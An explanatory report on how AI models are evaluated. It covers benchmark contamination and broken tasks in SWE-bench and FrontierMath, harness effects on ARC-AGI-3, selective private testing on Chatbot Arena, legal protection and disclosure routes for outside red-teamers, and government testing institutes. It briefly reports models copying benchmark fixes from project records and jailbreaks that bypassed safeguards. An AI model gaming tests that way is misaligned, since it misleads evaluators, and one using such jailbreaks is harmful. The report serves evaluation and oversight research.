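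The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI audited and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. But if no model could pass any of those 82 without cheating, the highest possible score without cheating would be about 84%, so the leading models, at 80.9%, could gain only about 3 percentage points more.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its chain of thought included information about when the project had introduced a setting that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models about each task for up to 15 rounds to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task after seeing only its reference number.

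This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It is weaker evidence of how much their scores had gained, because OpenAI published striking examples without reporting how common they were. GPT-5 could also see the correct fix when it questioned the models, so it could have revealed the answer, though OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented as resistant to contamination. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks, which AI agents and engineers then examined. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%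 of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, about five months after making it.

These figures imply that some of the high scores were undeserved. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Overly lenient tests explain at most about 30 of those passes, since the agents' review classed 4.1% of the benchmark that way. On the rest, the model met demands that its instructions omitted or contradicted. It may have guessed well, already known the original fix, or copied it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

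OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and a company whose score has stalled has a reason to declare a test broken. Because the tasks are public, anyone can read the description, the tests and the original fix and decide whether OpenAI's engineers were right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 tasks that it could validate on its own machines.

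Publication made these checks possible, but they still took a long time. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, and most developers quoted scores from it throughout that period.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is an example of a secret benchmark. Epoch had mathematicians write several hundred original problems, which typically take a specialist hours to solve, and kept nearly all of them unpublished. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work.

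Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of OpenAI's sponsorship. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch would hold back for independent tests. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, and got it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a record FrontierMath score, in December 2024. Epoch then named OpenAI, but didn't explain until January 2025 who owned the problems or who could see them. By then critics were accusing OpenAI of manipulation, as Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

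Many of the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role either, and The Decoder reports that most believed only Epoch would use their work. It also reports that Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. The set of 50 withheld solutions was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. OpenAI's assurances about how it would use the problems were partly verbal. One participant in the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that a binding written promise would have exposed the company to more legal risk if broken.

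Outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, though none of this shows that it did. The contract also limited what the people who knew most could say. OpenAI's money probably made the benchmark possible, since Epoch had approached several other funders first. The arrangement could have worked much better if Epoch had disclosed it in November and finished the withheld set before anyone announced a score.

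Secrecy also protected the mistakes. On 11 May 2026 Epoch announced, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that a review with AI help had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June, and by then the proportion had grown to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the breakdown:

| Part of the benchmark | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
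|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements, scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. So the original benchmark was mostly reliable for comparing models, but its scores were too low for anyone using them to judge how far AI was from research mathematics.

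Epoch deserves credit for finding the errors and publishing the counts, but it did so about 19 months after the announcement. The delay was about the same for SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that the difficulty of checking mattered at least as much as secrecy. OpenAI needed at least six engineers for each SWE-bench Verified task it audited, while Epoch had help from AI in finding the errors. However, an outsider could have audited SWE-bench Verified at any time.

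### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC Prize, a US non-profit, also hides its questions but publishes much more of the evaluation procedure. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and their score depends partly on how many actions they need compared with ordinary people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 25 public games, released with 342 recordings of people playing them.

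The official scores come from other games, in what ARC Prize calls the "semi-private" set. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send these games through the developer's servers. It requires the developer to agree not to keep the data, but concedes in its testing policy that some may leak over time. To avoid this risk, ARC Prize keeps a separate private set that it never sends to commercial services. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes such a set for the earlier ARC-AGI-2, with 120 tasks that decide the results of a prize competition.

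ARC Prize defends the semi-private set by releasing a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year and by tracking the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. A model that had trained on the public tasks would normally do better on them, so a shrinking gap may mean that the hidden tasks have leaked as well. Tracking the gap can only reveal large leaks. If each set had 120 tasks and a model could solve half of them, chance alone would often produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points in either direction, which would hide a leak that raised scores by five points.

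The controversy over ARC-AGI-3 was about the harness. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. ARC Prize had published its harness, so OpenAI's engineers could look for the cause. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest entries once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old entries with compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

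ARC Prize responded by reporting two scores, one for each of two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes testing OpenAI's new model on the semi-private games in September, using each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. Astra's best score with this harness was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long records, and Astra reached 99.9% with it.

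Memory seems to explain most of the gap. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting, well above its best result without the adapter. The adapter runs were also faster and used about half as many tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. Leaked questions can't easily explain the gap, because both harnesses used the same model and the same games.

Many readers saw only the higher of Astra's two scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only the second score came from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement. If ARC Prize had reported a single score without naming the harness, no outsider could have corrected the mistake.

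The Standard harness score is better for comparing companies, since no developer designed the harness around its own model. The adapter score is more useful to a regulator who wants to know what Astra can do in practice, because customers will use the model with its memory switched on. However, testing with the adapter is less transparent. Even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter carries from one step to the next, while the notes in the Standard harness appear in public replays.

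Open procedures also let outsiders hold the evaluator to account. ARC Prize states in its policy that no semi-private run may cost more than $10,000, but all twelve of the Astra runs it published cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. ARC Prize may have had a good reason for the exception, but it didn't give one in its announcement. Its funding arrangement is cleaner than FrontierMath's was. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it names its donors and gives none of them access to the hidden tasks.

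### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, has no fixed questions to leak. Users type whatever they like, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its weakness is that companies have unequal access to private testing and data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that the operators had let a few companies test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from users' votes, while 83 models with public weights received about 30% between them.

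A company can raise its score by testing many versions of a model, even if none is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only through luck in the voting. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. If the standard error is 10 rating points, the company gains about 20 points by reporting only that score.

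The Arena's operators replied that any developer could submit more models for testing, and that they were not treating one company unfairly just because another chose to test more often. New votes after a release should also gradually correct a lucky score, which answers the statistical point fairly well. But a company that has tried 27 versions has also learned which style of answer voters like, and new votes won't remove that advantage. The simplest remedy would be to publish how many versions each company tested.

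### Compromises between open and secret tests

Evaluators have several ways to keep some questions secret while giving outsiders something to check.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Part-public set, as in ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath | The harness, the scoring and the quality of the published questions | That the hidden questions are similar and no worse |
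| Delayed release of the whole set | Every question, answer and score, after the test has retired | The scores while people are still using them |
| Rotating questions, as in successive ARC-AGI versions | Whether a model that did well on old questions also does well on new ones | That the new questions are as hard as the old ones |
| Trusted holder, as in NIST's programme | Who holds the questions, who pays for the work and what procedure they follow | The questions and the marking |

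On 27 July 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a program to evaluate AI models on test sets it keeps secret from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can volunteer their models for these blind tests. Outside researchers can contribute datasets, and in return NIST tells them how leading models perform on those datasets. The first tests cover models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. NIST plans to expand the program in four phases, starting with a small number of models and tasks, and warns that early results may not predict performance elsewhere.

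NIST doesn't sell models or depend on fees from the companies it tests, so it has less reason than most to favour any of them. The researchers who contribute data are a further check, because they know their own questions and would notice a strange result. But a voluntary programme can't test a developer that doesn't take part. And if a model runs on its developer's servers, NIST will have to send its questions there, as ARC Prize does.

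Outsiders could learn much more from partly public test sets than they usually do if the evaluator chose the public questions at random. FrontierMath now has 12 public problems. If 42% of a benchmark's problems contain errors, the chance that 12 problems drawn at random contain none is 0.58¹², or about 0.1%. Competent mathematicians could have discovered from 12 such problems that something was badly wrong, without seeing the other 338. An evaluator who picks the public examples by hand will tend to pick good ones, so they can't be used to check the rest. Ideally, someone other than the evaluator would make the random selection.

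Delayed release allows the most complete check, but it comes too late for decisions about the models under test. It also gives the holder a reason to be careful, since others will eventually read every question. To prevent unannounced corrections, the holder can start by publishing a cryptographic hash of the test, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. When the questions are released, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they are the originals. An evaluator can also keep the questions hidden but immediately release the marks for each item under coded labels, so that outsiders can recalculate the averages and see which items every model fails. Those items are a good place to look for errors, as the SWE-bench audit showed.

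Rotating test questions deals with contamination most directly, but it makes progress hard to measure. If a model scores 80% on last year's questions and 60% on this year's, either the old ones had leaked or the new ones are harder. Evaluators can separate these explanations by testing both sets on older models whose training ended before either set existed. Gasser and colleagues go further and propose that every major evaluation expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. This would have helped with SWE-bench Verified, which stayed in use mainly because everyone else was still reporting it.

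Mathematics benchmarks can avoid secrecy altogether by using unsolved problems. Everyone can read the questions, but a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has found. Epoch AI has assembled 68 such problems, each stated in Lean, a programming language in which software can check a proof. Fifty of the Lean statements were already in a public collection from Google, and Epoch AI had AI write the other 18. It warns that some of the Lean versions may contain mistakes, in which case a valid proof could prove the wrong thing. People or models have since solved 17 of the 68 problems. Epoch AI lists every solution and links to the proof and, for its own attempts, the transcript, where these are public. It also compares the dates of solutions with the end of each model's training data, since a problem stops being a fair test once its solution is online.

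Few other subjects have questions that are unsolved, easy to mark and safe to answer in public. Tests of dangerous abilities will probably need a trusted holder, and outsiders can most usefully ask for a second holder with different funding.

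## Researchers who test AI without a company's agreement

Most people who might want to test a chatbot have no contract with its developer. An academic, a journalist or a curious customer can open an account, ask questions and record the answers. They can choose what to test and publish without approval, freedoms that contracted evaluators often lack. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders found in released models. For example, requests in less widely spoken languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards, and customers could remove a model's safety training with the developer's own fine-tuning service. But these testers work on the developer's servers and under its rules, and the developer can close their accounts.

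### What an ordinary account allows

Customers accept terms of service that forbid certain uses. To find out whether a model will write malware or hate speech, a tester has to ask for some, which breaks the terms. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven developers' policies in early 2024 and found that the terms ruled out tests for most of the sensitive flaws. They also describe researchers choosing less sensitive subjects, such as text instead of images, to avoid trouble. That evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had decided to do the research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave up.

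Developers enforce the terms mainly by suspending accounts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, without warning or explanation after he showed that its model reproduced copyrighted images. A suspended tester can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, as well as other projects that depend on the same account. Opening a new account is difficult if the company has blocked the tester's credit card and email address. Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, and found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

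Lawsuits are a more remote risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue over unauthorised access to its computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets it sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted work. According to CyberScoop, the Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the CFAA, but companies can still sue. Research on bias or toxic output may not count as security research. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law needs to cover such research explicitly.

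The Library of Congress, which reviews the DMCA every three years, removed part of the risk in 2024. According to Dark Reading's *Library of Congress Offers AI Legal Guidance to Researchers*, the Library ruled that some methods do not violate the act, including re-registering after a ban and bypassing rate limits. It declined to create a general exemption for researchers, and the CFAA still applied. In Longpre and colleagues' account, the closest thing to a lawsuit against a tester is OpenAI's defence against the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

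Rate limits restrict what a tester can prove. Suppose an account allows 50 messages an hour. A tester sending them around the clock could collect 3,000 replies in two and a half days. If none contained a failure, that would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take nearly seven years. Programmatic access is faster, but the tester has to pay for it, while a developer would normally cover that cost for an invited evaluator.

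The model may also change during the study. Developers update models without changing their names, so a later tester can't tell whether a different result means the first tester was wrong. Sometimes a developer withdraws a model altogether, and any outside study of it has to stop at once. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all users.

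Finally, Longpre and colleagues point out that outsiders usually can't tell what caused a refusal. A filter may have blocked the question, the model may have declined it, or the interface may have cut off the reply. Researchers using an ordinary account can therefore learn a lot about what customers can get from the product today, but little about what the model could do for someone who got past the filter.

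Testers can avoid nearly all of these obstacles by downloading a model whose weights are public, since nobody else can suspend or update a copy on their own computer. This is partly why Longpre and colleagues found so much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models. But many of the most widely used models are closed.

### Protection from lawsuits and from losing an account

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour made up of two promises from developers. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claims, and waive its terms of service for that research. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for traditional security research, but had reserved "final and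 sole discretion" over who qualified, so a researcher who embarrassed them could not count on being covered.

Even a generous promise of this kind cannot exempt researchers from criminal law, and in some countries generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. The promise also doesn't stop the company from suspending researchers' accounts, which costs the company far less than a lawsuit and happens far more often.

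The technical safe harbour deals with account suspensions. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any it closed by mistake. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers beforehand and give them access keys traceable to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could run an open appeals process, ideally with outside reviewers.

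In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. OpenAI had already widened its own safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, but its scope remained ambiguous. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, still concluded that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

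### Where to report a flaw

A tester who finds something dangerous then has to decide whom to tell. In 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a reporting system, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) summarises. At the time, people either emailed the developer, often without any visible result, or posted the flaw on social media. Their proposal combined a standard report form and the 2024 protections with a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to every affected company and keep a public record of how each responded. Such a centre makes sense because the same flaw often affects several companies' models, especially if they were trained on similar data.

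Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting AI flaws, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They had compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that filing the same flaw with a dozen organisations could take a day or more. With FLARE-AI, users enter six pieces of information, can fill in up to 30 more optional fields, and get a single report prepared for many recipients. At its launch in July 2026, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but this did not commit them to act on the reports.

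By late 2026 the developers had adopted only pieces of these proposals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe the routes open to someone who had found a jailbreak that August:

| Developer | Route for outsiders | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme (paid reporting) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | The tester must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, replies and findings |
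| Anthropic | A similar bounty programme | The agreement covers even flaws that Anthropic has fixed |
| Anthropic | A separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no non-disclosure agreement; publication once the timing is agreed |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No promise of action; jailbreaks excluded from its vulnerability programme |
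| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply to a serious report in 2025 |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks excluded from its vulnerability programme |

Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, so both would benefit from better terms. But the terms they quote are strict. A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on two companies' models and reports it to one under a non-disclosure agreement may not be allowed to warn the other.

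Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, since the open one followed the government's action over Fable 5. A better reason to be stricter about weapons is that nobody can take back a leaked method for extracting instructions. That justifies keeping the prompts secret, but once the company has fixed a flaw, it doesn't justify a ban on revealing that the flaw existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest roughly this compromise, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.

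Companies can also adopt a ready-made legal promise. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), a company that adopts it agrees not to sue, grants limited exemptions from its terms, and supports the researcher if someone else sues. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a firm that builds a product on another developer's model could not protect testers from that developer. The article does not name any company that had adopted the safe harbour.

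Anthropic's new usage policy, in force from 12 November 2026, bans sustained, pointless cruelty towards the company's models. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) notes that this ban does not extend to model testing and research. This exception is narrower, since it covers only one new rule and gives testers no general right to break the others.

### The bad-actor objection

Developers have good reason to be cautious, because someone who wants a weapon could claim to be a researcher, and a request for dangerous information looks the same from either. In 2026 Anthropic cut off several users whose work resembled bioweapons research and who had hidden their location and purpose. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the company never determined whether the users meant harm.

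Longpre and colleagues answer partly with rules of conduct. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed time (usually 90 days), avoid harming users and stop if they came across private data. Anyone who broke the rules would lose protection. HackerOne applies the same principle to security research and does not count extortion, for example, as good faith. The idea comes from an earlier proposal for social media research that bases protection on what researchers do instead of who they are.

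This answer seems sufficient for the promise not to sue. A person trying to build a weapon is unlikely to be deterred by a civil suit over terms of service, and would lose the protection anyway. The argument is weaker for the promise not to suspend accounts. If someone with a protected account obtains usable instructions for a nerve agent, closing the account afterwards does not undo the damage.

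Advance registration helps with this. Researchers would record their affiliation, purpose and plans before starting, and the company could check any flagged account against the register. An independent body, such as a university or a public research programme, would review applications and appeals, so that a company could not use "safety" as a pretext for excluding its critics. But registration again makes access depend on who the researcher is. It favours people with institutional backing, and a journalist investigating a company may not want to disclose the investigation. Longpre and colleagues concede that the scheme would achieve little if companies accepted only a few friendly partners.

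The sensible compromise is to require registration only for tests where a single success could be catastrophic. Someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women could rely on the rules of conduct alone.

### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

Even a tester with full protection sees only their own conversations. Social media researchers can at least read public posts, but chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders know little about how people use these systems. CDT (2024) called on companies to share chat logs with researchers through methods that protect privacy. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reports the results of such an experiment, which the company believes is the first of its kind.

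Three teams took part: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 without reading any of them. They used Anthropic Insights, a tool that works in several steps:

1. The researchers write questions to ask about every conversation, such as "what task is the user working on?"
2. Claude reads each conversation on Anthropic's servers and answers the questions.
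3. Software counts the multiple-choice answers and groups similar open-ended answers into clusters.
4. Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
5. The tool drops or merges clusters with too few users or conversations, and Anthropic's staff review the rest before sharing them.

The teams had first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text.

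Stanford's team found that more than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such tasks themselves. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones. METR and Oxford had not finished their write-ups when Anthropic announced the pilot.

Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that would help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The agreements explicitly allowed the teams to publish findings inconvenient for the company. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company asked for some corrections to how the teams described the tool's methods. These are fairly good terms, but "confidential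 information" could cover a lot if a company were less friendly to the researchers, and Anthropic's own research team made the final decision on what data to share. Anthropic also chose partners it already knew and paid for running the tool.

Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed in each study, and told the teams why. It says it withheld descriptions of misuse only where they explained how users got around its safeguards. In Stanford's study, the affected clusters were 1.9% of the total but contained 4.28% of the conversations. Anthropic also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results.

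The main weakness, as that removal illustrates, is that nobody outside Anthropic could check whether Claude had answered correctly. Anthropic warns in its guidance that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if it is asked for one, and that it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". When Anthropic validated the tool in 2024, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly match their cluster's description. But it had tested only questions about topics, not the questions about people's emotions or Claude's behaviour that Oxford was studying.

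METR compared Claude's guesses at how long tasks would take without AI with times from an earlier study of developers, and the two correlated. But they could correlate even if Claude's guesses were all wrong by the same factor. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, a task that took an hour without AI and 30 minutes with it would appear to be four times as fast with AI instead of twice as fast. The estimate of total time saved would then be wrong, though the comparison between old and new models would still hold.

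The sample also excluded business customers and use through Anthropic's programming interface, and the coding data came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on it. Because the tool suppresses small clusters, rare but severe harms may not show up. After a privacy audit by Imperial College London, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, which will make such harms even harder to see. The auditors spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Their brief did not include testing whether the data was accurate.

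### Access that a regulator approves

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives "vetted researchers" a right to data from social media, other online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, normally in the country where the company has its European base, often Ireland. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, or the measures platforms take against those risks.

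If the regulator approves, the company must hand over the data. It has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator then decides. Under Anthropic's pilot, a team that Anthropic didn't know or trust had no such way to get access, and Anthropic can end the programme at any time.

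The European law is of limited use to most of the testers in this section. It covers a chatbot only if the service counts as one of these platforms or search engines, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers covers access to models separately. Journalists without a research affiliation can't become vetted researchers, though the act gives some non-profit bodies a narrower right to public data. The act also doesn't extend access to data about a service into permission to attack it, so a tester looking for jailbreaks would still need a safe harbour.

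For usage data, however, a regulator could let outsiders check Claude's answers, which nobody outside Anthropic could do in the pilot. An approved researcher could read a random sample of 1,000 conversations in a secure room and compare them with Claude's answers. If the true error rate were 3%, the researcher could estimate it to within about one percentage point. In a study of 250,000 conversations, this would mean one more person reading 0.4% of them.

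## Government institutes that test in confidence

Government testers can already examine models that ordinary researchers have not seen. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart both receive models from leading developers before release, and the US body can bring in national security experts from other agencies. But developers take part voluntarily, and outsiders see only some of what the institutes find.

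The US body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". The centre's core work, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, stayed largely the same.

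### What developers hand over

In May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are "ongoing", with updated terms, according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, states that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part.

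This isn't enough to tell how much access the centre has. NIST gives no minimum testing time and mentions neither fine-tuning nor the chain of thought. Access to a version without safeguards is only one part of AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale, so the centre could have less than AL1 or much more. Its terms may also differ between companies.

UK AISI has been more open about what it wants from developers. It has asked for a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, a way to switch off the safeguards, fine-tuning access, regular discussions with the developer's own testers, and a guarantee that the developer won't log its prompts. Developers decide what to provide, and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

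### No power to delay a release

Neither institute can stop a release. If UK AISI discovered a week before a launch that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, it could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer would decide what to do. NIST describes its own agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements". In May 2026 the US centre also lacked permanent legal standing, because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. (The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over developers.)

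That month the Trump administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review of models before release, but in August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

Other parts of the US government have had more influence over who gets a model. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed it. The stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

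Anthropic appeared to comply with the administration's request. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the company did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic twice declined to submit a model within a month. UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn the request, a change covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

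A request from a foreign government, with no legal force, seems to have been enough to cut UK AISI off from an important model, even though the institute's budget is about eight times that of the US centre. Any country with no leading developers of its own has the same problem, and can't solve it by hiring better testers.

### What the public sees

UK AISI publishes a fair amount, including the cyberattack study in which scores rose with more tokens, its open evaluation software, Inspect, and a report on trends in frontier AI. Its director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not tested the Mythos model, but outsiders still lack a full explanation.

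The US centre has become less open. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and that by August Congress was asking why. The centre receives $10 million a year and has struggled to keep a director. One lost the job within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not yet released the testing framework either.

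The centre's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help run the centre. Cairncross's office had asked developers to hold models back from the UK. In November, two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people told AP that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

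Outsiders can learn little from the total of 40 evaluations because they don't know how often developers refused a test, how many tests found a serious danger, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

### Arguments for and against confidentiality

Some of this secrecy is necessary. An assessor may need to know classified facts to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and explaining why the advice is right could reveal those facts. A full report on cyber or biological tests would likewise contain questions and answers that an attacker could use. Even a short statement that a model is unusually good at one step in making a weapon might tell people where to look.

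Confidentiality also makes cooperation easier. A company that hands over an unreleased model without its safeguards risks a leak and embarrassment before a launch. Under a voluntary scheme it can stop sharing models, so an institute that published every bad result immediately might soon have none to test. De Zoete credited "trusted relationships" for UK AISI's access to a range of major models, and he is probably right.

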